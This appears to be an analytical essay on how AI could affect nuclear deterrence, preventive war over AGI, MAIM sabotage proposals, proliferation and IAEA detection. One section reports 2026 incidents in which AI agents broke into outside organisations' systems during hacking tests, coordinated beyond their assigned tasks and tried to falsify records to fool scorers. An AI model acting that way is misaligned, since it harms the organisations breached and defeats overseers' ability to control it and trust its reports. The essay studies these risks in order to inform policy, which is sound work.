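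In the first survey, the automatic threat raised the public's estimate of the chance of a Russian nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points, compared with the explicit threat under Putin's control. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 11% to 20%. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automatic threat was still more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

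The members of parliament were harder to convince, putting the chance of a Russian attack at about 39% in both explicit versions. Even so, their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later wrote without qualification that automation made the threats more credible, but the evidence from politicians supports only the claim that it made them more willing to back down.

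The experiments probably overstate the advantage a real government would gain. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Russia would have trouble proving this in reality, because it could keep a secret off switch and would have good reason to want one. Participants were also reading a short story, with no allies to consult and no soldiers already fighting. The explicit threats in the first survey also worked to Russia's disadvantage by increasing support for British military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament.

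Removing the person who might refuse to carry out a nuclear threat makes the threat more credible, but that person might also notice a false alarm. With the error rates in the first row of the table, about ten out of eleven automatic launches would be mistakes. Members of the public in the first survey recognized some of this danger, rating an accidental Russian launch about 13 points more likely when the system was automatic. The ratings from members of parliament showed no significant difference.

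## Could the race for advanced AI, or loss of control over it, start a nuclear war?

AI could still lead to nuclear war even if every nuclear power kept it out of warning and launch systems. A government might attack a rival because it fears what the rival's AI will soon be able to do. AI systems might also act against the people running them and set off a conflict between states.

### The case for striking early

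Most writing on the first danger concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the common belief that the first country to build AGI could win any conventional war, because it could put millions of artificial scientists, hackers and drone pilots to work. That country would also have a reason to attack before its rivals caught up. But a rival could deter the attack without matching its drones, as long as it could still destroy the attacker's cities with nuclear weapons.

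Goldstein and Salib conclude that the race matters less than whether AGI can defeat nuclear deterrence. The winner will not "rule the world" if deterrence holds. But if AGI can defeat it, the danger of war begins before anyone has finished building AGI. A country that is behind in AI and expects to lose its deterrent next year may think this year is its last chance to act, while it still has one.

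State A could promise never to use its AI against State B, but B could not enforce the promise once A had the AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think this makes preventive war especially plausible. A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before it becomes too strong, whereas a pre-emptive attack aims to strike first when the rival's own strike seems imminent. A race would also leave governments less time to calm a crisis or negotiate limits.

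B could instead try to save its deterrent. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI could easily disable nuclear forces, but they think a frightened government might take great risks to protect its own. It might let lower-ranking officers launch if the president is killed, or build a system that fires automatically unless leaders regularly send it a coded signal. Even if leaders had a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing each daily signal, the system would have about a 3.6% chance of firing by mistake within ten years.

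They also suggest that a weak state could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. That threat is doubtful, because the soot in nuclear winter studies comes from burning cities.

### What would B gain?

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why fear alone may not lead to an attack. Suppose B's leaders see a 20% chance that A's AI will leave them defenceless. They think a missile attack on A's data centres would have a 50% chance of preventing this and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. The attack would lower the risk of being left defenceless by ten percentage points and raise the risk of nuclear war by the same amount, so it would make sense only if being left defenceless were worse than nuclear war.

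Secret sabotage looks better than a missile strike. If it works a quarter of the time and leads to nuclear war 1% of the time, it lowers the risk from A's AI by five percentage points and raises the risk of nuclear war by one. A frightened government is therefore much more likely to try it. But sabotage may only delay A, and if B has to repeat it ten times, the total risk of nuclear war rises to almost 10%.

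Past behaviour fits this calculation fairly well. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's, but none of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

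*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to think the 20% in the example is too high, or at least that B couldn't know it. In one of its essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country behind in AI can still bid high if its survival is at stake.

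This limits how much A could take from B, which gives B less reason to attack. But it also means that a dispute over AI could end in a nuclear war that no one planned, because each side might keep escalating, believing the other would stop. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis.

Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a small lead may not give a country much power over its rival. If A's AI is at level 30 and B's is at level 15, A might dominate B, but a lead of one level may not be enough. B can also narrow the gap by stealing A's models. If advantages build up gradually, B may never reach a point where it has to act or surrender.

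Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote another of the essays, assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. AI has since advanced so quickly that the first assumption looks much less safe. The second still seems reasonable, although a panicked government might not rely on it.

Mueller mainly argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Uncertainty about who is ahead should make B less confident that an attack is necessary or would hit the right target, but it also lets B imagine the worst. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity is the real danger and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. His objection seems stronger, since competitors in a fast race have good reasons to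 keep their progress secret.

China may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then copy the results and put them to use faster. Destroying the laboratories would then be counterproductive, because China would want spies inside them.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of a preventive war to be low. They also found that a state was more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If so, the danger would continue after one state won the race, because the winner might attack a rival's laboratories to stay ahead.

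A might also fight more wars elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with a large AI lead to win conventional conflicts that don't threaten its rivals' survival. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think such wars might not greatly increase the risk of all-out nuclear war, but that may be too optimistic, because nuclear powers can misjudge which interests a rival considers vital.

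### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an influential proposal to use the threat of sabotage to control the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

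They argue that A could dominate B if it controlled a superintelligence, and that everyone would be at risk if A lost control of it. B would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished. If A knows this, it has little reason to begin.

B's options form a ladder:

1. Spying on the project.
2. Secret sabotage that spoils the AI's training.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
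4. Missile strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are easy to disrupt by quieter means. A country could try to protect its computers by putting them deep underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

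To keep this arrangement stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. This proposal is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

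Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to relying on missile strikes, but a weaker one to sabotage, which has to disable only the most advanced project.

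The lack of a clear threshold is a more serious problem. In nuclear deterrence, B retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, B has to judge, probably from incomplete intelligence, when A's software is about to become too dangerous. If B waits too long, A may be able to stop B from acting at all. Each side would therefore be very suspicious of the other and feel pressure to act early. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

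Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how this could lead to nuclear war. AI companies and governments will improve their security, partly by using AI to find and fix flaws. If sabotage stops working, missiles will be B's only remaining option. A may also hide its most advanced project, and B may then attack a data centre that it wrongly believes contains the project. Even if B's missiles carried conventional warheads, A would have only minutes to decide whether they were nuclear.

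They also think MAIM could only be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers work without huge data centres. Yet they don't reject it, since it might slow a race that also carries a risk of nuclear war. They can't say whether MAIM or the race carries the greater risk, and nobody else has shown which does.

### Does a shared danger slow the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that states may not hold back even if the race could end in a disaster for everyone. In a simplified version of the argument, there is a chance *p* of a global disaster in which each side loses *D*, whoever deploys first. If no disaster happens, the first to deploy gains *V* and the other gains nothing.

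If A goes first, it can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. If it waits and B goes first, it can expect −*pD*. The difference, (1 − *p*)*V*, doesn't depend on *D*, so A has the same reason to go first however terrible the disaster would be. Nuclear deterrence works differently because A can avoid retaliation by not attacking, so the harm from retaliation doesn't cancel.

The result depends on B going ahead whatever A does. If A's restraint makes B more likely to wait, *D* matters again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which both sides can hold back if they decide before the race begins and the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believed in 2025 that no real race between governments had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies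 published many leading models openly. They warned that a country that starts racing may convince its rival that it has to race too.

MAIM is meant to make the harm depend on A's choice again by punishing whichever state races. It might do that, but only by adding a risk of war that neither side would otherwise face.

### Riding it out

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making it less frightening to come second in the AI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is meant to prevent a disaster during the race and leave leaders with as many choices as possible however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

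The idea comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive an attack. B has less reason to strike early if it expects to withstand whatever A's AI can do, and A gains less by attacking B's data centres if they can survive sabotage.

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, also relies on resilience but adds formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr also calls for better intelligence about rivals and enough investment that the United States never falls far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, which would give each side time to adapt. If AI improved suddenly, resilience built for the previous year's threats might not be enough.

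These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether states should protect their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller see protection as a way to reduce the temptation to attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues see it as a sign that a state is preparing to build a superintelligence that nobody can stop. If one state protected its data centres to make an attack pointless, it might provoke an attack from a rival that accepted MAIM. The two governments would need to discuss what such protection meant before either built much of it.

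Resilience is also expensive. Mueller's 2025 essay notes that a defender pays most of the cost in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever is still unprotected. Still, the Rideout strategy seems safer than MAIM for preventing nuclear war, because it doesn't require anyone to attack a nuclear power based on a guess about its software.

### When AI acts against its operators

The second danger is that an AI system pursuing its own aims could cause a war even if no government wanted one. It might deceive leaders about an enemy's plans, break into military networks, or make one country appear to be attacking another. Mueller's essay sets aside the most dramatic version, in which AI takes over large military forces and starts wars itself, as unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

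In 2026, AI companies had the first large incidents in which their systems broke into outside organisations without permission. In the biggest, in July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

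One of the investigations was by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some had been trying to cheat because the test's designers had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

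The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. They succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is very different from deceiving a president, but people use the same kind of record to check whether an AI system is behaving as it should. METR's evidence is limited because the investigators had so much of it to review that they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes.

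Anthropic found smaller cases when it reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In September Anthropic assessed these cases together with a fourth. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

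Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 test records, missed the fourth case, and that a wider search of 481 million records found no more. Finding four cases in 481 million records doesn't show how often a model would break into something if it could, because most of those records probably gave the model no opportunity to do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

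None of the published accounts of these incidents describes an agent reaching a nuclear system or trying to. The agents were taking part in hacking tests, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such behaviour in its models. They got into ordinary organisations' computers, whereas a nuclear launch normally requires valid codes and physical steps by crews. But the incidents do show that capable AI systems can cross boundaries their operators thought were secure, and that hundreds of them can work together for days on something nobody asked them to do.

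The more plausible route to nuclear war is a misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan. Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers, and Washington would have to persuade it that nobody had ordered the attack. If the network also carried messages for China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders might fear that they were losing control of those forces.

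MAIM would make that explanation even harder to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training is so unpredictable that sabotage can look like an ordinary fault. States that sabotaged each other's AI projects would have reason to treat a rival's accidents as attacks, and to suspect sabotage when their own systems failed. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to report escaped agents quickly and to help each other trace them.

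### How much would smaller arsenals help?

If a preventive attack or an AI-provoked crisis led to all-out war, smaller arsenals would save many lives. Cutting arsenals from thousands of warheads to a few hundred could rule out the worst nuclear winter scenarios. But the cuts would do little to reduce the harm from a limited exchange, since a country with 300 warheads can fire ten as easily as a country with 3,000.

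Smaller arsenals would also do little to stop a preventive attack. B would strike A's data centres because it fears A's AI, which would be the same whether A had 500 warheads or 5,000. Cuts might even make B more afraid if they left B with a force that looked easier to destroy.

If an AI system got into a launch network, the danger would depend more on how ready the weapons were to launch than on how many there were. A false order could not launch a warhead stored apart from its missile until people had moved the warhead and fitted it. Taking weapons off alert would therefore give people more chances to notice that something was wrong, even if no government dismantled any warheads.

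Disarmament offers less protection against an AI powerful enough to defeat every such safeguard, because abolishing nuclear weapons would remove only one of its means of mass killing. In Hendrycks and colleagues' example, an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity with biological weapons spread by robots. Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons, or even a country's leaders, and doubts that nuclear war would then be among the five biggest problems. An AI that depended on power stations and data centres might also avoid a large nuclear war, which would destroy many of them.

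## Does AI make it easier for more states to get nuclear weapons?

AI could increase the number of nuclear-armed states by making a bomb easier to build or by giving more governments a reason to want one. Motive matters at least as much as ability, because many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten advanced members of the NPT that know how to produce nuclear material from start to finish and have never made a weapon.

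### The material is the hard part

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large plants, specialised equipment and years of work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent more than 80% of its money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made these materials. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4%, so even if AI had done all of its work for free, the project would have saved only a small part of its total cost.

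Outsiders have been able to design a nuclear bomb since at least the 1960s. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

The plants also usually reveal a secret programme. Allison and Herzog point out that a team could assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, but producing the material requires large buildings or gives off detectable emissions. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material.

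Terrorists face the same barrier. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, acknowledges that a group might build a crude device using public information, but describes access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck. Governments keep most of this material behind guards and fences.

### What AI could add

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, which was funded by a Pentagon agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year asking specialists how AI might affect weapons of mass destruction. They call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question, and most thought AI could speed up simulation, component design and some factory work, but not replace fissile material or hands-on skill.

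This kind of help is most useful to a state with good engineers and some nuclear industry, which could use AI to find faults in its plants and search decades of technical literature. Established nuclear powers gain less because they have already refined their designs, and a group that has to ask a chatbot basic questions probably can't act on the answers.

The specialists answered before the models of late 2026 existed, so they probably underestimated how much expert advice AI can now give. Their answers about nuclear material hold up better, because advice alone can't produce enriched uranium.

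Allison and Herzog are more worried. They think AI could pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that engineers normally learn by working beside someone experienced. They consider Montgomery's counterargument that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as states with weak institutions did in the past. They reply that AI is a general-purpose product, so most countries already have people who use it well, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone force. Nobody has to build an AI specifically for nuclear work either. Companies train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for it, and some of that skill carries over. The reply is convincing for design and calculation, but less so for running a plant, where people learn mostly from equipment failures.

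The two studies also differ on manufacturing. Allison and Herzog think AI combined with 3D printing could let a state make parts that export controls now stop it from buying. Bajema and Zarka's specialists expected modest gains and doubted that printing would work for the most sensitive components.

A state could use AI to find suppliers and write convincing paperwork for a front company. But the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea without AI, so AI would mainly save effort. It might help more with secrecy, because if it let a programme employ 200 specialists instead of 2,000, fewer people could defect or talk.

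AI could also help hackers steal weapon designs. Bajema and Zarka warn that classified data becomes more exposed as nuclear laboratories digitise it. But anyone who stole a design would still need fissile material to build a weapon.

### What AI companies test and block

Anthropic has published the most about nuclear safeguards for its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began testing Claude in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous information. A company can't easily run such tests alone, because the people who know which answers would be dangerous can't legally tell the company.

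In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that distinguishes conversations about nuclear weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The US National Nuclear Security Administration supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with a private company. Anthropic then wrote artificial test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

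The overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, seeing no false alarms in the test is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Dangerous conversations are so rare in real use that even at a much lower rate, most alarms would be false, as with missile warnings. Anthropic saw some false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and a second tool that reviews flagged conversations together cleared them. The 5% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed matter less, because someone working on a bomb would ask many questions and the monitor has to catch only one. However, at launch it covered only part of Claude's traffic.

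Anthropic's announcement gave no results from the NNSA's tests, so outsiders can't tell how much Claude could help a weapons programme. Developers publish much more about other weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports expert trials and risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but its summary of catastrophic risks has no nuclear entry.

Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) gives the AI industry's explanation, which is that secrecy makes tests hard to design. It adds that because nuclear material is the bottleneck, testing security at nuclear sites may be more useful than testing the models. This conclusion suits the Forum, which represents AI companies. The Forum also held its workshops with VCDNP, where Zarka works, so the three reports aren't independent. Still, the Manhattan Project's accounts support the same conclusion.

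The Forum is more concerned about theft and sabotage. A model could piece together a site's layout from scattered public documents, help plan a raid, or write messages that deceive the staff. Existing safeguards may not stop this. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. A classifier built to detect weapons development might not flag a question about guard shifts.

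These controls don't apply to a model that users run on their own computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a government can run the models itself and retrain them on its own documents. Company safeguards therefore work mainly against amateurs, who are the least likely to obtain fissile material.

### Why more governments might want a bomb

More than 30 countries rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Keeping that promise could lead to the destruction of American cities, so allies have always had some doubts about it. For years, polls in South Korea have found that around 70% of the public would like the country to have its own bomb. AI could increase allies' doubts if it helped an enemy win a conventional war before American forces arrived. It could also reduce them if it improved missile defences and so made American leaders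 less afraid of retaliation. For now, allies probably worry more about American politics than about AI.

AI has already made targeting for conventional attacks faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) cites reports that an operator can approve 80 targets an hour with Project Maven, a Pentagon targeting program, and 30 without it. A former Israeli military lawyer said that AI does in a week what once took about 20 intelligence officers 250 days. Ford, a former senior US arms control official, cautions that outsiders can't judge how good the targets are.

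A government that expects to lose such a war quickly may want a weapon that would make the attacker stop. Ford notes that even the largest nuclear powers, the United States, Russia and China, have considered using or threatening nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough conventional attack. If Goldstein and Salib are right that nuclear weapons would protect a country that had fallen behind in AI, countries without nuclear weapons have a new reason to want them. This motive is still mostly theoretical, since no government seems to have publicly given AI as its reason for wanting a bomb.

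The attacks on Iran are a more immediate influence. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had uranium enriched to near weapons grade but no bomb. The two countries fought Iran again in 2026. No country has bombed North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons. Other governments could conclude that Iran should have stayed further from a bomb or that it should have built one.

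Allison and Herzog use political scientist Vipin Narang's terms for the ways a state can pursue nuclear weapons. *Hedging* means developing the ability to make a bomb under cover of a legal civilian programme while putting off the decision to make one. *Hiding* means building a bomb in secret, and *sprinting* means racing openly to build one. Iran's experience makes hedging look less safe, which is unfortunate because inspectors can watch a hedging state much more easily than a hiding one.

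### Would surveillance and air strikes put them off?

The opposing view is that AI makes it more dangerous to seek a bomb. If analysts can find a secret plant soon after construction starts, and an air force can destroy it, the government building it has wasted its money and risked a war. Allison and Herzog agree that strong detection encourages restraint. They add that a state which suddenly fears discovery might pause, give up or rush to finish a bomb.

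Air strikes have a mixed record of stopping nuclear programmes. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret programme, which inspectors largely missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. Strikes can also make inspection harder. After the June 2025 attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's enriched uranium was.

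The threat of bombing also deters only countries that might plausibly be attacked. The United States is very unlikely to attack South Korea, which has some of the best nuclear engineers in the world. South Korea has more to fear from sanctions and the loss of American protection, and AI doesn't change either of those threats. Better surveillance and strikes may therefore deter some of America's adversaries and lead others to hide their nuclear programs more carefully, while having little effect on its allies.

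### Reactors for data centres

AI could also spread nuclear technology by increasing demand for electricity. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes efforts to weaken nuclear safety rules and to use generative AI to speed up licensing, partly to power data centres.

Power reactors pose less of a proliferation risk than the plants that make or recycle their fuel. A country could adapt an enrichment plant to make bomb material, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used fuel. A country that buys a reactor and imports the fuel gets neither kind of plant. Much of the new demand is also in the United States and China, which already have nuclear weapons.

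The amount of new nuclear power that data centres might need is also manageable. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that their electricity use would rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. Demand may turn out higher, but if reactors supplied that whole increase, the world would need about 67 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, less than a fifth of what it has now.

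The risk comes from the enrichment and reprocessing plants that governments might build alongside the reactors. Some new reactor designs use uranium enriched to just under 20%, which is much closer to weapons grade than ordinary fuel. A country that wants to keep the option of building a weapon can also cite its electricity needs when it asks for an enrichment plant. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. South Korea had wanted this long before the data-centre boom, so AI isn't the cause, but growing demand for electricity will make similar requests harder to refuse. Data centres add a small proliferation risk, most of which suppliers could remove by guaranteeing fuel from existing plants and not selling the technology to make fuel.

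### How inspectors use AI

The IAEA's inspections and monitoring, known as safeguards, are meant to detect any use of civilian nuclear material for weapons. The agency's cameras at nuclear sites, about 1,400 in total, record far more footage than people can watch. Software can learn what normal work at a plant looks like and flag unusual events, such as someone moving a container at the wrong time, for an inspector to review.

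Analysts use similar methods on satellite images. A program compares pictures of a place over time and marks new buildings, digging or unusual heat. Intelligence agencies search trade, shipping and financial records for purchases that make little sense for the stated buyer. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes in its sensor data.

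Allison and Herzog describe these uses without giving measured error rates. They say that combining AI with thermal images has shown early promise, but that finding sites automatically remains difficult because states disguise them.

Even a fairly inaccurate program could help find secret nuclear plants. Suppose it examines 10,000 industrial sites, one of which is a secret plant. If it recognises such a plant 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites, it will flag about 100 ordinary sites and probably the secret plant. That ratio of false alarms to real ones would be dangerous in missile warning, but analysts searching for a plant have weeks to order better images, check imports or ask for a visit, and they have about 100 sites to investigate instead of 10,000.

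The IAEA can't inspect a site just because software flags it. Its broader powers to look for undeclared activity come from the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to accept. It also has to persuade its member governments, which may be hard if the evidence is a score that nobody can explain. Allison and Herzog add that promising tools can go unused for years because of disputes over sovereignty, commercial secrecy and testing. Detection has tended to improve in bursts after failures. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network led to better analysis of trade.

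### Can detection keep up?

A state hiding a nuclear weapons programme is more likely to finish undetected if the work takes less time. Suppose the work takes ten years and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it each year. The chance of finishing undetected is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI cuts the work to seven years, that chance rises to 21%. Outsiders would need about a 27% chance of discovery each year to bring it back to 11%.

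Allison and Herzog built a larger model of this race. They give concealment a score *P*, which starts at 20 and can rise to 120, and detection a score *D*, which starts at 50. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(*k*(*P* − *D*)))

where *k* is 0.4 with ordinary detectors and 0.6 with much better ones. With *k* at 0.4, the chance of detection is 89% when concealment is five points behind and 21% when it is five points ahead. The model therefore works almost like a switch, and the results depend mainly on when *P* overtakes *D*.

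They assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average, because ten capable states might each have a 0.5% chance of starting one in any year. In some versions, states become up to four times as likely to try once concealment is far ahead of detection. Detection gets either two modest upgrades, in years three and seven, or three large ones, in years one, three and six. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

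| Time for concealment to double at first | Modest upgrades | Large upgrades | Modest upgrades, states tempted | Large upgrades, states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to think about the problem rather than a forecast, and some of its results are fragile. The 0.3% in the first row depends on ending the calculation at ten years. Under the same equations, concealment overtakes detection about four months later unless there is another upgrade.

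In the last row, detection falls behind because *P* can climb to 120 while *D* stops at 82 even with the large upgrades. If *P* could reach only 70, concealment would lead for about six months of the decade. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of AI capability, and there is little reason to think hiding a plant gets easier at that rate. As long as the plant still needs equipment, electricity and workers, detection probably keeps its lead.

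The model's most useful result is that, at the fastest pace, the risk rises from 33% to 76% when the opportunity makes states more likely to try. Allison and Herzog recommend reducing that temptation, for example with security assurances, and doing more environmental sampling to raise the minimum chance of detection above 10%. They write that a 15% minimum would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. But by their formula the number would fall by only about 6%, so reducing states' desire to try looks much more effective.

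### Which measures fit which problem

More money for safeguards would help most against states that hide their nuclear work. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards from its regular budget, less than the United States plans to spend on its nuclear forces in a day. Allison and Herzog want governments, the IAEA and technology companies to develop detection tools together, and soon. In their model, when concealment is improving quickly, a detection upgrade that arrives two years earlier reduces the risk more than one twice as large. Getting more states to accept the Additional Protocol would matter as much, because a lead from satellite images is of little use if inspectors can't visit the site.

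Export controls can slow states that need foreign equipment, and governments will have to extend them as 3D printers and machine tools improve. Allison and Herzog also want the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on military and dual-use exports, to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for weapons work. That would be much harder because the group works by consensus and includes Russia, and because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Restricting general-purpose software would also burden many legitimate users without making nuclear material, the main barrier, any harder to get.

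Safeguards on AI models are comparatively cheap and may catch an amateur or warn of a planned theft. Guards, locks and good computer security at nuclear sites protect better against theft, because they work no matter what software the thief used.

None of this helps much with a government that could already build a bomb and is deciding whether to. Allies need to believe that someone will defend them, and adversaries need some assurance that they won't be attacked if they stay within the NPT. These needs can conflict, since the forces that reassure South Korea also frighten North Korea. The American promise to defend South Korea also rests partly on nuclear weapons, so if South Koreans saw cuts to the American arsenal as abandonment, their country could become the tenth nuclear state.

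## Do these threats argue for fewer nuclear weapons or for more?

An AI threat to nuclear stability isn't always a reason to disarm, because cuts that reassure one country can frighten another. The threat may give states a new reason to reduce their arsenals, strengthen an existing one, or require a remedy unrelated to the number of warheads. It may even be a reason to build more. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether reductions would make nuclear war less likely or less deadly.

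### Sorting the threats

The table covers only the chance of war, because cuts would limit the damage of an all-out war whatever started it.

| Threat | Would cuts make war less likely? | Effect on the case for disarmament | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps one state destroy another's nuclear forces | Cuts to first-strike weapons might, but very deep cuts could do the opposite | A new reason to disarm, and a new objection | Forces that are harder to find |
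| AI causes errors in warning and command | A little, though alert levels matter more | Strengthens the accident argument | Independent sensor checks and more time to decide |
| A state attacks a rival's AI projects | Hardly | Adds little | Agreements about AI |
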